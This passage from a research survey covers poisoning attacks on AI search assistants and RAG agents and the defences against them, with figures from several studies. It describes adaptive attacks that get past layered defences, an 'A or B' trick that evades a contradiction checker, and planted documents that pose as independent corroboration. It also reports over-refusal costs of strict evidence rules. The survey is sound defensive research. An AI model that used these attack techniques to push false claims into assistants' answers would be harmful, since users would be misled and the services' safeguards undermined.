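Researchers have proposed several successors. *PRA-RAG* (2026) takes samples of three passages from the eight it retrieves and combines them into one representation that a few planted passages should not be able to distort. Its standard test plants 20% of the results, rounded down to one passage in eight. The other seven are far more than a data void would usually supply. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also looks for a consensus among passages.

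*SeCon-RAG* argues that earlier defences based on voting often fail when many passages are planted, and that those based on aggressive filtering can remove useful passages when few are planted. Its own method filters first by meaning, then by consistency between documents.

The largest reported improvement comes from *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which combines several defences. On the full Natural Questions collection, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1%. But attackers who adapted to the defence could mislead several layers with the same text, because all the layers relied on the same retrieved evidence.

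Testing a defence against a fixed attack shows little about how well it will work once it is public and attackers can adapt to it. Researchers also differ on what counts as adapting. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested its defence against planted texts reworded by GPT-4 and human annotators. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) filters passages using the model's internal attention patterns, and tested that filter against text tuned to get past it. Rewording is much easier for an ordinary marketer, because tuning requires technical skill and usually a copy of the model.

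Shen and colleagues designed an attack on their own contradiction checker. If the true answer is A and the false one is B, the planted page makes the model answer "A or B", which the checker rarely treats as contradicting A. In a test with 50 retrieved pages, an attacker's page that ranked first reached the final selection for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for the usual attack.

Accuracy was no lower with the new attack (57.8%) than with the usual one (55.2%), because the model often chose A when it wrote the final answer. That is reassuring for factual questions, but an answer of "A or B" would satisfy an advertiser. Even the usual attack got past the selection step for most questions when its page ranked first, but for only 0.8% when it ranked last.

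### Searching for corroboration

An assistant can also look for more evidence before it accepts a claim. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with the research agent DeerFlow and three language models. In the first, they added an instruction to the user's request that the agent should treat retrieved information as unverified and support important conclusions with primary sources or independent evidence. In the second, another agent checked the finished report claim by claim, searching for evidence and correcting the text.

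| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Each range covers the three models. Using both defences worked best for two of them. The third, Intern-S1-Pro, adopted 57% of the false conclusions with the instruction, 58% with the checking agent and 62% with both.

The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, including the planted documents, so it could find the false claim again and treat it as confirmation. The researchers suggest this is why adding the checker made Intern-S1-Pro's result worse.

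The default test used three planted documents per task, each naming a different institution as its source. An agent looking for independent evidence could mistake them for three separate confirmations. The experiment did not vary the number of planted documents with the defences switched on, so it does not show how much this agreement weakened the defences. Multiple documents that agree seem more dangerous to an agent that checks for independent evidence than to an undefended agent, against which one document was nearly as effective as three.

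Live search has the same problem. A second search about an invented wristband may find the seller's other articles, and a search about 6 Nimmt! would have led from Stoner's website to his Wikipedia paragraph. A better check would be to look for evidence that should exist if the claim were true, such as a tournament organizer's results page. The assistant would have to treat a missing page as a warning, although many small events don't publish one.

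Telling a model to be careful does not help if it cannot search for more evidence. Dahal and Xiong added a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt of a system limited to five passages. When one passage was planted, the warning raised endorsements of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. DeerFlow's results improved after a similar instruction, possibly because it could run more searches or because it used larger models.

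### Declining to answer or adding a warning

In a data void, an assistant could say that it has too little evidence. It would only have to detect that few independent pages address the question, without identifying the false page.

Stricter rules make the system refuse more legitimate questions. The score detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested made the system refuse to answer whenever they raised an alarm, which blocked about one clean question in 100. A rule that required two independent sources would refuse far more often, because many true facts appear on only one site. A village shop's opening hours, for example, may be only on its own website.

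Such a rule would have stopped Germain's ranking while it was on a single page, but it would have stopped Stoner's championship claim only if the assistant had detected that the Wikipedia paragraph relied entirely on his website.

Warning users about a weak source, instead of refusing to answer, still gives them the information. The assistant could give a shop's opening hours and add that they come from the shop itself, or say that the only source for a hot-dog championship is the supposed champion's website. Assistants don't do this reliably. Only 26.8% of the answers that used Guerra and colleagues' planted pages expressed any doubt.

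Shen and colleagues suggest that when credible pages disagree, a system could summarize each view or ask the user a clarifying question. They leave this for future work.

### What companies have announced and what outsiders can measure

Liu and colleagues sent their findings to the ten AI search services, with advice on limiting reliance on single domains and detecting suspicious timing. Six acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future product work. Liu and colleagues report no later test of whether this had any effect.

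DeepSeek went further by announcing a filter against GEO manipulation, but the announcement does not show how well the filter works. DuckDuckGo corrected one false claim that journalists had already exposed.

Outsiders could test these defences by repeating the Fudan team's ten-topic trial on the same platforms with new invented names. They would also need to check how well each service answers ordinary questions, since a service could do better in the trial by ignoring new pages.

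OpenAI's deep-research agent cited far less user-generated content than Gemini's. Zhang and colleagues note that the difference could come from what the agents retrieve, which sources they select or how they cite them. Even if OpenAI deliberately avoids forums, that would not protect its agent from a false product page on a company's own website.
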